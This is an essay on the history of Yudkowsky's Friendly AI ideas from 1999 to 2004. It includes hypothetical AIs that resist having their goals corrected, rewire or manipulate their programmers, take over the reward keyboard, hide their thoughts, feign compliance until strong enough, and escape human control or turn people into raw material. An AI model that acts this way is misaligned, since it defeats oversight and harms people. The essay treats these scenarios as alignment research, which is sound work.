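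Yudkowsky expected the interim goals to appear anyway. A programmer who knew this could combine them with default goals, so that the AI would look for an objective morality and fall back on the defaults if there wasn't one. Nick Bostrom had proposed a similar compromise in February 1999.

Yudkowsky's evidence that the defaults would last came from his own mind. When he thought interim goals were enough, he would have said he had no others. He had since adopted a "split-case" view, with one set of goals in case morality was objective and another in case it was subjective, and he hadn't slipped back. This gave him "some confidence" that an AI built on the same model wouldn't either. The evidence is weak because he was a human whose desire to live came long before his theory about it. An AI would have no such desire to support the second set of goals unless somebody gave it one.

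Samantha Atkins had also argued that rebellion doesn't require a human past, because any intelligent system will consider resisting if others control it and stand in the way of its goals. "Precisely," Yudkowsky answered. He argued that if an AI's goal is to be friendly to humans and humans interfere, it will remove the interference without harming the humans, because that would defeat its goal. He expected such an AI to invent nanotechnology and make itself independent of human interference. He called it the Sysop, because it would manage all the matter in the Solar System as an operating system manages a computer.

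So he had no plan to control a Friendly AI, and everything depended on its having the right goal. He thought he could write a complete set of instructions for the Sysop immediately if he had to, but only by taking "dangerous shortcuts", chiefly relying temporarily on trustworthy humans. He admitted that he was still thinking it through, and that he would have to drop his other work at some point to write a web page about Friendly AI.

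### One goal at the top

The web page grew to nearly the length of a book. It began in January 2001 as a section of "Coding a Transhuman AI". A draft started circulating among transhumanists on 18 April, and the Institute released *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* on 15 June. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose actions benefit people and don't harm them, however intelligent it becomes. He briefly summarized its goals as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He stressed "involuntary" because he assumed the AI would mostly let each person decide for themselves questions such as whether life is better than death.

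Yudkowsky took his idea of caution from engineering. A cautious engineer designs a toll bridge for ten times the expected number of drivers, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks, whereas a cautious investor assumes only half the expected number will use it. He argued that designers of Friendly AI should likewise assume that the AI will become superintelligent within weeks or hours, that it will have its own nanotechnology, that it could hide its thoughts, and that its programmers will make fundamental philosophical errors. The programmers must still avoid any mistake they can't recover from, because nobody will be able to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky also thought that such a rapid rise to superintelligence was the most likely outcome.

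The design distinguishes supergoals, which an AI pursues for their own sake, from subgoals, which it pursues only because they lead to something else. Friendliness is the only supergoal, and everything else, including self-improvement, gets its value from Friendliness. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an action is worth 14.81 and an earlier event has an 83% chance of leading to it, so the event is worth 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If new information lowers the action's value to 10.06, the event's value automatically drops to 8.35.

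An AI that controls a city's traffic and wants smooth traffic for its own sake might run over pedestrians to increase speeds. It would feel no hostility toward them, but it would never have considered that running them over is bad. A Friendly AI wants smooth traffic because people want to get places, so it has no reason to favor a plan that kills them. Friendliness doesn't have to overrule the AI's desire for speed, as one of Asimov's laws would, because the AI has no separate desire for speed.

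For the same reason, Yudkowsky told programmers not to make self-improvement a second supergoal. They would want the AI to improve itself because a more capable AI could help more people, and he thought the AI should want it for that reason too. This resembled his earlier advice to explain things to an AI instead of locking them in. But the explanations now led back to a goal the programmers had chosen, rather than one the AI was supposed to discover, as in 1998, and he would once have called that a coercion.

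### Goals that can be wrong

The obvious danger is that the programmers choose the AI's goals badly. Yudkowsky described an AI that is certain of three supergoals when a programmer tries to delete the third. The AI refuses because, if it allowed the change, its later self would work for only two of its three present goals. Yudkowsky had argued at length against this point when Bostrom made it in 1999, but his 2001 design was meant to avoid the problem.

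He illustrated the problem with four imaginary conversations in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In the first, the programmer protests that this isn't what he meant by love. The AI sees that changing its goals would lead to fewer copies, so it carries on.

Before the second conversation, the programmer gives the AI a higher goal of keeping him satisfied with its goals. The AI offers to rewire his brain to make him as satisfied as possible.

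In the third, the AI treats what he says as evidence of what a sane version of him would want. It accepts the correction at once, but it has already transformed the Midwest. The fourth is the only one in which it checks with him before doing anything, because it has learned that its goals have been wrong before and that waiting ten seconds does little harm.

To get an AI like the fourth, Yudkowsky wanted it to treat its supergoals as guesses about something outside itself, an approach he called "external reference semantics". The AI has a description of Friendliness but recognizes that the description may contain mistakes. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, then the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. Because the AI is aiming at Friendliness itself rather than at its current description, it has no reason to protect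 that description from correction.

Yudkowsky worked out what happens when a programmer corrects such an AI. Suppose the AI thinks an action X, such as giving medicine to a patient who has refused it, is 90% likely to be Friendly. The AI imagines 100,000 possible worlds and divides them according to what is true and what the programmer says.

| What is true | Programmer calls X Friendly | Programmer calls X unFriendly | Programmer says nothing | Total |
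| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

The programmer types that X is unFriendly. This rules out every world except the 9,009 in the middle column, and X is unFriendly in 9,000 of those. The AI's estimate that X is unFriendly jumps from 10% to 99.9%, and it drops the plan. Nobody has forced it to do anything, since it wanted to be Friendly all along and has just learned more about how. (Silence would have raised its confidence in X from 90% to about 95%, because programmers are more likely to speak up about bad ideas.)

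The AI also has a reason to consult its programmers. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, it has a 50% chance of choosing correctly by itself and a 90% chance if it asks them first. Preventing them from answering would make it more likely to fail at its goal, so it should help them maintain communication.

The correction is so powerful because the AI believes that programmers condemn a Friendly action only once in 10,000 times, which gives the 9 in the table. If they did so once in a hundred times, there would be 900 such worlds, and the AI's estimate would rise only to 91%. At once in ten, it would end up at 50%. The AI's confidence in the programmers comes at first from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky called this "an unfortunate circularity" but didn't think it fatal, because an AI can test whether people are reliable. If they say they are 99% certain but are right 80% of the time,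 it will learn to read "99%" as 80%. For that reason he told programmers never to lie or exaggerate to an AI, even to frighten it away from something dangerous.

That is good advice, but the test works better for facts than for values. An AI can check a programmer's claim that curiosity leads to discoveries by being curious and counting the discoveries. It has no similar way to check the claim that X is unFriendly, because nearly everything it knows about Friendliness comes from its programmers. It also has less reason to listen to them as it becomes more sure of itself. An AI that expects to choose correctly 90% of the time with or without advice gains nothing by asking for it.

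Yudkowsky also warned that if typing certain words raised or lowered the weight of an AI's goal, calling that weight a probability wouldn't make it one. Such an AI would really be pursuing whatever adjusts the weights, and it might take over the keyboard. He described in detail how an AI with the right attitude would behave. He thought external reference semantics would be fairly simple to add to an existing AI that stated its goals explicitly, but nobody had yet built an AI that had to demonstrate the right attitude.

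### Repairing the programmers' mistakes

An AI that believes everything its programmers say will copy their mistakes. Yudkowsky wanted it to learn to recognize those mistakes, starting with typing errors. When a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling, the AI can learn that he had an intention, that he mistyped it, and that the intention matters more than what he typed. Next it learns about errors of fact, where the programmer meant what he typed but was wrong.

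The deepest errors are in the programmer's moral reasoning. Yudkowsky called the principles by which people arrive at their moral views "shapers". One example is that a rule should apply equally to everyone. An AI that knows a programmer's shapers can notice when one of his conclusions doesn't follow from them. If a programmer is sure that something is wrong but doesn't know quite why, he should say so, and the AI should keep looking for the reason even if the argument he gave fails.

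The AI was eventually supposed to be able to correct its whole design. It would regard itself as the product of its makers' intentions and treat anything that had interfered with them, from stray radiation to a bad theory of goals, as an error to undo. If someone later wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, the AI should be able to rebuild itself to follow that book. Yudkowsky hoped that any competent team would then end up with the same Friendly AI, whatever its members believed. He admitted that the team would have to get some of the content right at the start, just as a program needs enough working code before it can improve the rest.

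This hope depended on people's moral views agreeing once their errors were corrected. Yudkowsky proposed using only what nearly all humans share. He thought people's selfish wishes would cancel out, because everyone favors themselves, while their altruistic wishes would add up. In his example, a boy and a girl argue over a candy bar. The boy wants all of it, and the girl wants to split it evenly. Giving him three-quarters would be a compromise between their demands, but it wouldn't be fair.

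Most people would agree about the candy bar. They would probably also agree, as Yudkowsky suggested, that an AI shouldn't exterminate humanity to solve a mathematical problem. It is much less clear that they would agree about euthanasia or the treatment of animals, even if all their factual mistakes were corrected. He wanted a majority of humanity to settle any disagreement about basic fairness, but people also disagree about whether a majority should have that power. He called his conclusions about this part of the design "very tentative".

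### Why an AI wouldn't rebel like a human

Yudkowsky argued at length against the fear that an AI would come to resent its makers and rebel. He gave the example of someone punching a young AI in the nose. A human would feel a surge of adrenaline and clench his fists, but the AI might think only that a fist had hit its nose and that it should avoid standing there next time. Before it could think of hitting back, it would have to work out that the attacker meant to do damage, that his target was the AI itself and not, say, its memory chips, and that people are less likely to strike if they expect to be hit in return.

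Humans skip this reasoning because they inherit an instinct for retaliation, which helped their ancestors survive. Yudkowsky argued that such instincts are complicated machinery and don't appear in source code by accident. He also didn't think an AI would later give itself the instinct to save time. It could repeat the reasoning almost instantly, so an instinct might make it 1% faster at most, and would sometimes make it retaliate when that was a bad idea by its own standards. He said the same about selfishness and political ambition, which he thought evolution had added to human minds, so a designer who never added them would have nothing to suppress.

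This is a good argument against the resentful robots of films, but it is much less reassuring about AIs in general, because an AI can oppose people without resenting them. The AI with three certain supergoals resists its programmer without feeling anything. Yudkowsky knew this, and wrote that even an AI trying to exterminate humanity wouldn't make speeches about how humans had had their time.

Kindness is as much a product of evolution as revenge, so it shouldn't appear in source code by accident either. He accepted this about friendship, writing that any intelligent AI would cooperate with people while they could help or hurt it, but that loyalty that outlasts its usefulness would have to come from the programmers or from an evolutionary history like ours. An AI that became a superintelligence would soon have no further use for people. His 2001 account of minds gives no reason to expect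 ethical behavior, as he had in 1996, from an AI nobody had designed to be Friendly.

He came close to saying so in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*, which defines an "unFriendly" AI as one whose designers didn't use Friendly AI principles, or one whose Friendliness has failed catastrophically. He added that a near-human unFriendly AI starts shooting people, and that a more than human one "exterminates humanity" and takes us apart for spare atoms. Read literally, this means that any superintelligence built without the new design, including the one he had planned in 1998, kills everyone by default. But he was illustrating a definition, and he gave no argument there that every such AI would do this.

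Yudkowsky had begun to see AI research as dangerous. He wrote that Douglas Lenat had taken a tiny but real risk by switching on Eurisko, the program Yudkowsky had admired in his 1999 plan. Before the first atomic test, physicists had calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had asked a comparable question about Eurisko, and he found this disturbing.

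Few people outside Yudkowsky's circle shared the worry. The published version of *Creating Friendly AI* opens with praise from Eric Drexler and Ben Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. But when *Wired* reported on Yudkowsky's work in April 2001, the computer scientist Alon Halevy replied that making an AI friendly would be easy compared with making it intelligent.

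Halevy's view has some merit. Yudkowsky himself thought it was probably harder to get an AI to learn what Friendliness is than to get it to want to learn, and that anyone able to build a dangerous AI would already have solved the general problem of learning. But if an AI can pass from human level to superintelligence in hours, nobody who has just solved the learning problem will have time to work on making the AI want to learn Friendliness. Forgetting that step could also be fatal, even if it is easy.

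### A change by halves

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky explained his change of mind differently than in the memoir. He wrote that he had relied entirely on the possibility of objective morality for at least a year or two before "switching back to normative altruism". He stopped doing so when he realized that even an objective morality might need some starting content from the programmers. Once he was thinking about what to specify, he could also accept that there might be no objective morality and ask what would be worth doing in that case.

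This version doesn't mention Atkins. The two accounts are compatible, since one explains why Yudkowsky wanted a fallback and the other why he no longer thought it illegitimate to write one. The earlier account is probably the better guide to his reasoning, because he wrote it within about a year of the change. He didn't conclude in either account that his old view was false. He still considered objective morality "one of the possibilities", and he wanted a Friendly AI to cope equally well whether or not such a morality existed.

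Yudkowsky revised *The Singularitarian Principles* on 19 April 2001, the day after the draft began to circulate. In the revision, he recalled having once been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and added in brackets that this was "probably true". He had also believed that such ethics would look like kindness and love, which he now marked as "unknown". He wrote that things had become "a bit more complicated" with the invention of Friendly AI. If there was no ultimate good, he would choose endless growth for every human being, but he refused to hope for that if it went against an ultimate good. The fallback therefore protected Atkins only if life turned out to be meaningless, and the old rule still applied if life had a meaning that required his death.

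He also kept the statement that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible. In another post from the memoir, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky explained that he had changed so much of the design and so little of the strategy because in 2001 he regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life was meaningless. This let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and later a 20% chance, without having to think that the whole project was a disaster.

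The earlier numbers show why this was comfortable. At 10% doubt, building a superintelligence without the fallback scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. At 20% doubt it scores −2, which is worse than not building one, so even a fairly small doubt would have been a reason to stop. With a fallback that works, the scores are 9 and 8, so he could keep building despite his doubts, as long as he didn't doubt the fallback itself.

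In 2008 Yudkowsky thought he should have stopped and reconsidered everything he had built on the assumption that AI couldn't be dangerous. At the time, he instead repeated his old arguments against banning technologies and still believed that researchers should share their results openly. He had dropped the open-source project, but he never said that he didn't know how to build a safe superintelligence, and the Institute still planned to start coding as soon as it had enough money.

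*Creating Friendly AI* supports him on this last point. In it, Yudkowsky named himself as the expected lead researcher "when coding begins on our own AI effort". He described a "flight recorder" that would preserve every moment of an AI's thinking, so that people could later search for the instant when it decided to hide something. He thought a recorder was worth having but doubted that the Institute could afford one from the start. The cheaper substitute was a system, developed by the programmers with the AI's help, for logging its thoughts in readable form.

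## 2002–2004: Seeing that the old design would have killed everyone

While the Institute waited for enough money to start coding, Yudkowsky wrote a theory of how minds work. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin had asked him to write a chapter for a book on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle problems of any kind. By 8 April 2002, a reader of SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, was commenting on the draft. In the 2008 memoir, Yudkowsky starts the story of his change of mind with this chapter, although it was about intelligence, not danger.

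In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that no single principle explains intelligence, and that a mind has many parts that do different jobs and depend on one another. He described five levels of organization: code, sensory systems (such as vision), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that one discovery would explain intelligence.

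The paper also contrasts intelligence with the evolution that produced it. Evolution has no foresight, so it can't assemble a complicated organ all at once. If an eye needs five independent genes and each is present in 20% of a population, only one individual in 3,125 has all five. So each gene must spread because it is already useful for something. A human engineer can plan all five parts together. Yudkowsky concluded that people building an AI could depart from evolution's methods, but he advised them to do so anxiously, in case they left out something important.

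That April, Goertzel suggested on SL4 that evolution and the brain had more in common. He thought any general-purpose optimization method, including evolution, had a kind of general intelligence, though evolution used far more resources than a brain. Yudkowsky (2002) disagreed in *Patterns and intelligence*, writing that you can apply evolution to any problem, but it makes few of them much easier. Yudkowsky was comparing how well the two processes work, but by his later account, within a year or so he was more interested in what they have in common.

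### The third example

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a post from the memoir, Yudkowsky recalls that a reader named Emil Gilliam noticed how closely his plan for an AI resembled his account of the human mind, and asked whether it was too close. Yudkowsky called the alternative a "Completely Alien Mind Design" and answered that engineers probably couldn't build one, because they wouldn't understand it while building it. By 2008 he considered this an excuse. He wrote that people who don't understand flight suppose a flying machine needs feathers, but those who do can build one in almost any shape.

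He gave up the human model while writing an unfinished science-fiction story. The story involved a physical effect, with no mind behind it, that forced a particular outcome to happen. If outcome C had to happen, so did the earlier event B that led to it, and the still earlier event A that led to B. He now had three examples of things that push the future toward particular results: human intelligence, natural selection and the imaginary effect. He had contrasted the first two, but having a third led him to look for what they all shared. He arrived at the general idea of an optimization process, which is anything that steers the future into a small set of outcomes, whether or not it resembles a mind.

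Suppose the owner of a cold house has a device that works like the one in the story, and sets it so that the bedroom thermometer will read 25 degrees at midnight. A repairman might arrive a day early and fix the boiler, or the house might burn down. The device does not distinguish between these outcomes, because its setting specifies only the thermometer reading.

The device has no part that could judge that it should fix the boiler, or realize that the owner meant to ask for a comfortable bedroom. More power would let it force a reading a million times less likely, but its setting would still determine which reading it forced.

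An AI is different because it has a model of the world, so it might know that the owner wanted to be comfortable. But if it maximizes expected utility, it still chooses by score, like the program that routes parcels by a fixed table. What we meant affects its choices only if somebody has written a utility function that refers to our intentions.

According to the memoir, several statements about goals that had sounded sensible to Yudkowsky stopped making sense once he pictured a process of this kind. Before, he could talk about the wisdom needed to judge between goals, or about an AI realizing that its goals weren't what its programmers had meant. He blamed the word "goal", which suggests someone who wants something and might have second thoughts. In 2001 he hadn't known whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. Now he saw that it could steer the future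 toward any outcome, given the corresponding utility function.

Nick Bostrom had said much of this in 1998 and 1999, but Yudkowsky always had an answer, because he was imagining a mind that could step back from its goals and see that they were arbitrary. For an optimization process, stepping back is just another action, which it takes only if its existing utility function scores that action high enough. This adds little to Bostrom's argument, but once Yudkowsky thought of the AI as an optimization process, he could no longer imagine himself in its place.

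### Are minds optimization processes?

A reader called Roko objected in the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening* that some minds, including his own, don't work this way. He had also seen no evidence that minds turn into utility maximizers when they modify themselves. And he thought it dangerous to build a utility maximizer just because the mathematics is simple, since human values might not fit into it.

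Roko described a program that produces state A, then state B, then A again, forever. No scores for A and B explain this behavior, because a maximizer that preferred A would produce A and stay there. Another reader answered that you could score the whole alternating sequence 1 and every other sequence 0. Roko replied that if you can score entire histories, then anything counts as a utility maximizer. He was right, so calling a particular AI a utility maximizer in this sense doesn't help you predict what it will do.

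Yudkowsky agreed that humans aren't expected utility maximizers, but maintained that "the insight is the insight". To show in 2002 that intelligence doesn't guarantee good behavior, he needed only one possible kind of very intelligent process that behaves badly. The 1998 design was also a maximizer as described, since it chose whichever option had the highest expected value. Roko's objection does count against anyone who assumes, without further argument, that every advanced AI will be an expected utility maximizer.

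### What the 1998 design would have done

Yudkowsky looked again at his old goal system, in which the AI begins without values and tries to discover what is worth doing. He concluded that it would "definitely" have wiped out humanity, and for no purpose. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he says that, so far as the design was coherent enough to do anything, it would have turned everything within its reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He doesn't give the steps, so what follows is a reconstruction based on his descriptions of the design in 1998 and 1999.

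1. The AI acts as if some goal G is worth achieving, though it doesn't know what G is.
2. It gives a positive value to whatever would help with almost any goal. In 1999 Yudkowsky's examples were thinking about G and becoming smarter. Computers, energy and raw materials belong on the same list, because thinking requires computers, and doing anything about G will probably require energy and materials.
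3. The AI has no point at which it has enough of them. It doesn't know how hard G will be to find or achieve, so a little more could always help. It also avoids using up energy on other things, since it might need that energy for G.
4. People are made of useful atoms and live on a planet full of them. Nothing in the design gives the AI a reason to leave either alone, so it takes both.
5. If no fact about the world picks out G, the AI never finds it and keeps collecting.

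Suppose that turning a city into computers raises the AI's chance of achieving G by one in a billion, and that leaving the city alone doesn't raise it at all. If *u* is the probability that anything has value, converting the city is worth *u* times a billionth of the value of G. That is tiny but more than zero, and the design gave the AI nothing to weigh against it. The AI would therefore convert the city for any *u* above zero, even if it was nearly sure that nothing had value.

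In 1998 he had expected the AI to shut down if it became certain that nothing was valuable, which might have saved people if it happened early. But a program that reasons with probabilities can keep reducing *u* without ever reaching zero, and by the time it shut down it could already have used the Earth as raw material.

Yudkowsky's "definitely" is a little too strong, but he had good reason to expect the design to kill people if it worked at all. An AI that doesn't know its goal, G, might perhaps preserve living people as it preserves energy, because they could turn out to be part of G and it can't easily replace them. Bostrom had offered Yudkowsky a similar argument for protecting humanity as moral insurance. But an AI without any human values has no better reason to suspect that G involves people than that it involves beetles or bare rock. It might also decide that a detailed record of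 everyone would be enough, and use their atoms. The insurance argument works much better for an AI whose programmers have given it some reason to think that people matter, which the 1998 document told them not to do.

In 1998 he was prepared to accept human extinction if it produced something greater than humanity. Unused computers and stored energy would not have qualified, so this outcome would have been a waste even by his standards then.

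### From the best plan to "not ready"

Yudkowsky might have responded by just replacing one design with another, as he had in 2000 and 2001. But according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky 2008), in late 2002 he decided that he had to stop and say that he didn't know how to build a safe AI yet. Until then he had updated his beliefs without changing what he planned to do.

He found this hard to say, partly because of how it would sound. AI researchers respected people who had written code and gave some credit to those who would write it once they had funding. Someone who wanted to build a general AI but was still working out how had no recognized place among them. Yudkowsky also thought he had never really believed in failure. He could imagine nanotechnology wiping out humanity before the Singularity, but he had assumed that if people reached the Singularity, it would be too intelligent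 to go wrong.

He had argued for going ahead with his plan because it was the best one available, given that nanotechnology was coming, other AI projects were more careless, and people would die during any delay. In 2002 he saw that this could all be true and the plan could still kill everyone. He was, as he put it, "not being graded on a curve". If three plans offer survival chances of 3%, 2% and 1%, even the best of them will almost certainly end in disaster.

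This doesn't by itself prove that he should have stopped. If those three plans are the only ones, and doing nothing is no better than the worst of them, then he should take the 3% chance. But ranking the plans gives you no reason to feel safe, and it can distract you from looking for a fourth. Yudkowsky also argued that his ignorance had made the risk look smaller than it was, because someone who doesn't know how an AI's goals work can't estimate how much harm getting them wrong would do. When he explained the danger to other would-be builders, they would ask how he could be sure that their designs wouldn't work, as if being unsure were a point in their favor. He compared this to clever arguments for stepping on ground that may contain a landmine, and decided that the safe rule was not to proceed until he knew that the ground was safe.

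He tried not to be dramatic about it. He had been nowhere near able to destroy the world, so saying he had almost done it would have flattered him. But he didn't want to use the lack of code as an excuse, because he had fully intended to write it.

### Legg's objection

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, also thought this policy was risky. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he described Yudkowsky's position as solving the problem of Friendly AI before building a powerful AI. He expected anyone who worked on safety without a concrete design to miss important things, and he expected the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AI. The Institute was one small group among many, and it had set itself a harder problem and allowed itself fewer methods than the others, so he thought somebody else would probably build a powerful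 AI first. In that case, the Institute's work was unlikely to affect the future.

Vladimir Nesov, another reader, answered that arriving first is useful only if you bring something better, and that a team leaving out safety to save time is working toward destruction. Yudkowsky replied that safety isn't a component you can add to an AI or leave out. "Do the right thing", he wrote, "is not a module, it is the AI." He compared the problem to a blank wall, which doesn't get any lower when you are short of time. He thought people who kept watching their rivals wouldn't see what the problem required.

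Legg wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it. Given the choice, he preferred a machine that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought that worrying about safety was nuts.

Invented numbers can illustrate their disagreement. Suppose any AI built without regard to safety kills everyone. A very careful team has a 1% chance of finishing first, and people have a 90% chance of surviving its AI, so the overall chance of survival through that team is 0.9%. A team that takes some shortcuts has a 20% chance of finishing first. If people have a 10% chance of surviving its AI, the overall chance is 2%, and Legg is right. If their chance of surviving it is only 2%, the overall chance is 0.4%, and the careful team is the better bet. The two strategies are equally good if the chance of surviving the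 hurried AI is 4.5%.

So Legg's argument depends on whether partial care gives partial safety. Yudkowsky thought it gave almost none. He said he had already worked out a handful of basic problems, each of which seemed to him automatically fatal, and other builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. Nesov accepted that a plan with a known 1% chance of success would be worth using if doom were otherwise 99.9% certain, but he asked why anyone believed that a given hurried plan had even that chance. A commenter called Yvain argued that a team that cares about safety should keep studying it until the last moment at which it could still win. That seems sensible, but the team would need to know how far along its rivals are.

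Goertzel said that thinking about AI before building it was ordinary theoretical research, which many academics did. He doubted that theory alone would produce the big breakthrough, but he thought that if practical builders made one, people like Yudkowsky would be well placed to guide what came next. On that view, the Institute's work could be useful even if others built AI first, which weakens Legg's conclusion. Legg's forecast has held up well. The Institute never built a seed AI, and other organizations, including DeepMind, built the leading systems.

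### What Yudkowsky and the Institute wrote at the time

The memoir was written six years later, but posts from the time give some idea of when the change happened. In April 2002 Yudkowsky was still contrasting evolution with intelligence. On 7 November he recommended his paper to a reader who wanted to catch up on AI, which suggests only that he hadn't disowned it. A commenter on the memoir quoted a 9 December post in which Yudkowsky said he would like research organizations to work on enhancing human intelligence, and offered them his ideas if anyone would provide at least $100 million a year. The post might reflect new doubts about AI, but he also explained in it that the Institute worked on AI because nobody was paying enough attention to support the alternative, and the commenter couldn't tell whether he wrote it before or after the realization.

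A clearer sign is Yudkowsky's reply on 29 May 2003 to Bill Hibbard, a correspondent on SL4. Hibbard had suggested training an AI to value human happiness as experts recognize it in people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such an AI. He said the design would seem to work as long as the AI was too weak to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. After that, it would kill everyone without warning. Hibbard answered the next day under the heading "SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis", using the Institute's initials.

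Yudkowsky had imagined similar accidents before. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) includes an AI that wants to fill the universe with copies of its programmer, but he used that example to explain how a better design would let the programmer correct the AI. In the 2003 post, he said the disaster would actually result from a well-meant proposal. The post is consistent with the late 2002 date given in the memoir but doesn't confirm it.

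The Institute's new policy was public by 18 May 2004, when its new executive director wrote in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004) that it would not start any project that might threaten humanity's existence until someone had proved that the result would be good for all of humanity. In 2001 the Institute had given lack of money as its only reason for waiting. Emerson now wrote that the theory of how to build a seed AI was close to completion, but that the theory of Friendliness needed a great deal more work and the Institute was "not yet ready to start building".

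The Institute still wanted to build the AI. In the same bulletin, it announced that it aimed to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence. It had two confirmed team members, one of them Yudkowsky, and was looking for more, some of whom might begin work immediately. In its published answers to common questions, it still said that people who wanted to accelerate the Singularity should accelerate AI, but that they must also protect the AI's integrity. Meanwhile, it was trying to raise $10,000, which donors would match, to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary while he worked on the theory.

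Emerson evidently expected a short delay, since he wrote that the Institute was close enough to begin forming the team, but the delay lasted longer. When a reader asked Yudkowsky in 2008 how his past failures had affected his confidence, he answered that they had so far kept him from writing any code.

### "Coherent Extrapolated Volition"

That same May, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described three problems he now thought programmers had to solve to build a safe AI. The first was to keep the AI's goal fixed while it rewrote itself, which he considered relatively straightforward in theory. The second, choosing something good for the AI to do, was harder. The hardest was finding a way to specify a goal that wouldn't automatically wipe out the human species.

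He gave two examples of how that last step fails. An AI whose users press a reward button when they are pleased might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward. An AI trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces. In both cases the programmers know what they want and the AI does exactly what its goal requires, but the goal isn't what the programmers think it is.

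He wrote that wiping out humanity was the easier problem. People could do it by trying things until something improved itself, without understanding why it worked, or by using enough computing power, which gets cheaper every year and doesn't help with safety at all. His 1999 plan had included a "brute-force" seed AI as a fallback, but he now listed brute force among the ways to kill everyone.

Most of the paper concerns the second problem, what the AI should do. Yudkowsky's answer starts with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his instructions but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better, which is box B. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had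 "grown up farther together". It would act where these wishes agreed. He called the result humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's wishes were, as well as how many people shared them. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant descendants would probably care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that wouldn't be a reason to make people fill their lives with it today. But it might be a reason to stop them from destroying all of it. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was supposed to stop safely or call a programmer instead of guessing.

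Yudkowsky didn't think it would be enough to give an AI a list of good moral rules. He thought people have hundreds of separate drives, and that ten rules would leave out nearly all of them. He pointed to Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from harm so thoroughly that nobody has any liberty. He also asked what he would say to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Neither side would take advice to adopt the other's values, but each might advise the other to build an AI that worked out what everyone would want with more knowledge and thought, and he decided to follow that advice himself.

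If the AI's first calculation showed that people's extrapolated wishes favored some other arrangement, the AI was to replace itself with that arrangement, or shut down. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", someone who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before the AI did anything permanent. He was unsure whether this was wise. He thought any good future would shock people alive today in some way, just as the United States of 2000 would have shocked most Americans of 1800. A judge might therefore reject a good outcome because it was unfamiliar.

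On 12 June Yudkowsky explained on SL4 why he didn't want an AI that simply tries to satisfy people's desires. Such an AI could change people so that their desires were easy to satisfy. He wanted an AI's decisions to approximate the ones humanity would make, including decisions about the AI's own code. He admitted he didn't yet know how to define this formally.

The paper describes an aim, and Yudkowsky warned against mistaking it for a design. He wrote that what an AI's programmers want makes no difference unless the technical problems are solved. The paper also doesn't show that people's wishes would agree after so much extrapolation. If they didn't, an AI that worked as intended might accomplish very little. He revised his views within two days of writing the paper and thought he might abandon the whole idea in 2005.

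The new plan kept the old search for the meaning of life only as a remote possibility. Yudkowsky wrote that if some moral argument would convince any open-minded human who heard it, the AI would discover this while working out what people would want. He thought it quite unlikely that such an argument exists. Unlike the old design, the new plan gave the AI something to do even if there was no such argument.

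## Which later arguments for near-certain doom were already present by 2004

Most of the premises in Yudkowsky's mature case for near-certain doom appear in texts he wrote by 2004, but he often drew different conclusions from them then, and other people had published several of them before he was born. He set out the mature case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists forty-three points about why artificial general intelligence would kill everyone. He wrote there that he was twenty-one years into this "death game", which puts its start in 2001, the year of *Creating Friendly AI*. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the Institute's president, made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is that people will by default lose control of a superhuman AI.

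One of those people was Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he warned that if people start a machine they can't interrupt in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in a 1984 afterword to *True Names* that it is dangerous to stop trying to understand exactly how a machine will carry out our wishes. *True Names* is the Vinge story that set Yudkowsky on his course, but the library copy he read may not have included the afterword.

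| Premise | Earliest surviving text by Yudkowsky | Older or outside source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-improvement carries an AI quickly past human level | 1998, in detail | Good, 1965 |
| An indifferent AI uses people's atoms | December 1996 | Minsky, in part (undated) |
| Goals go wrong when an AI takes them literally | December 1998 | Wiener, 1960 |
| An AI's goals do not correct themselves | June 2001, for some designs | Bostrom, 1998–1999 |
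| Good outcomes are a small target | May 2004 | Minsky, 1984, in part |
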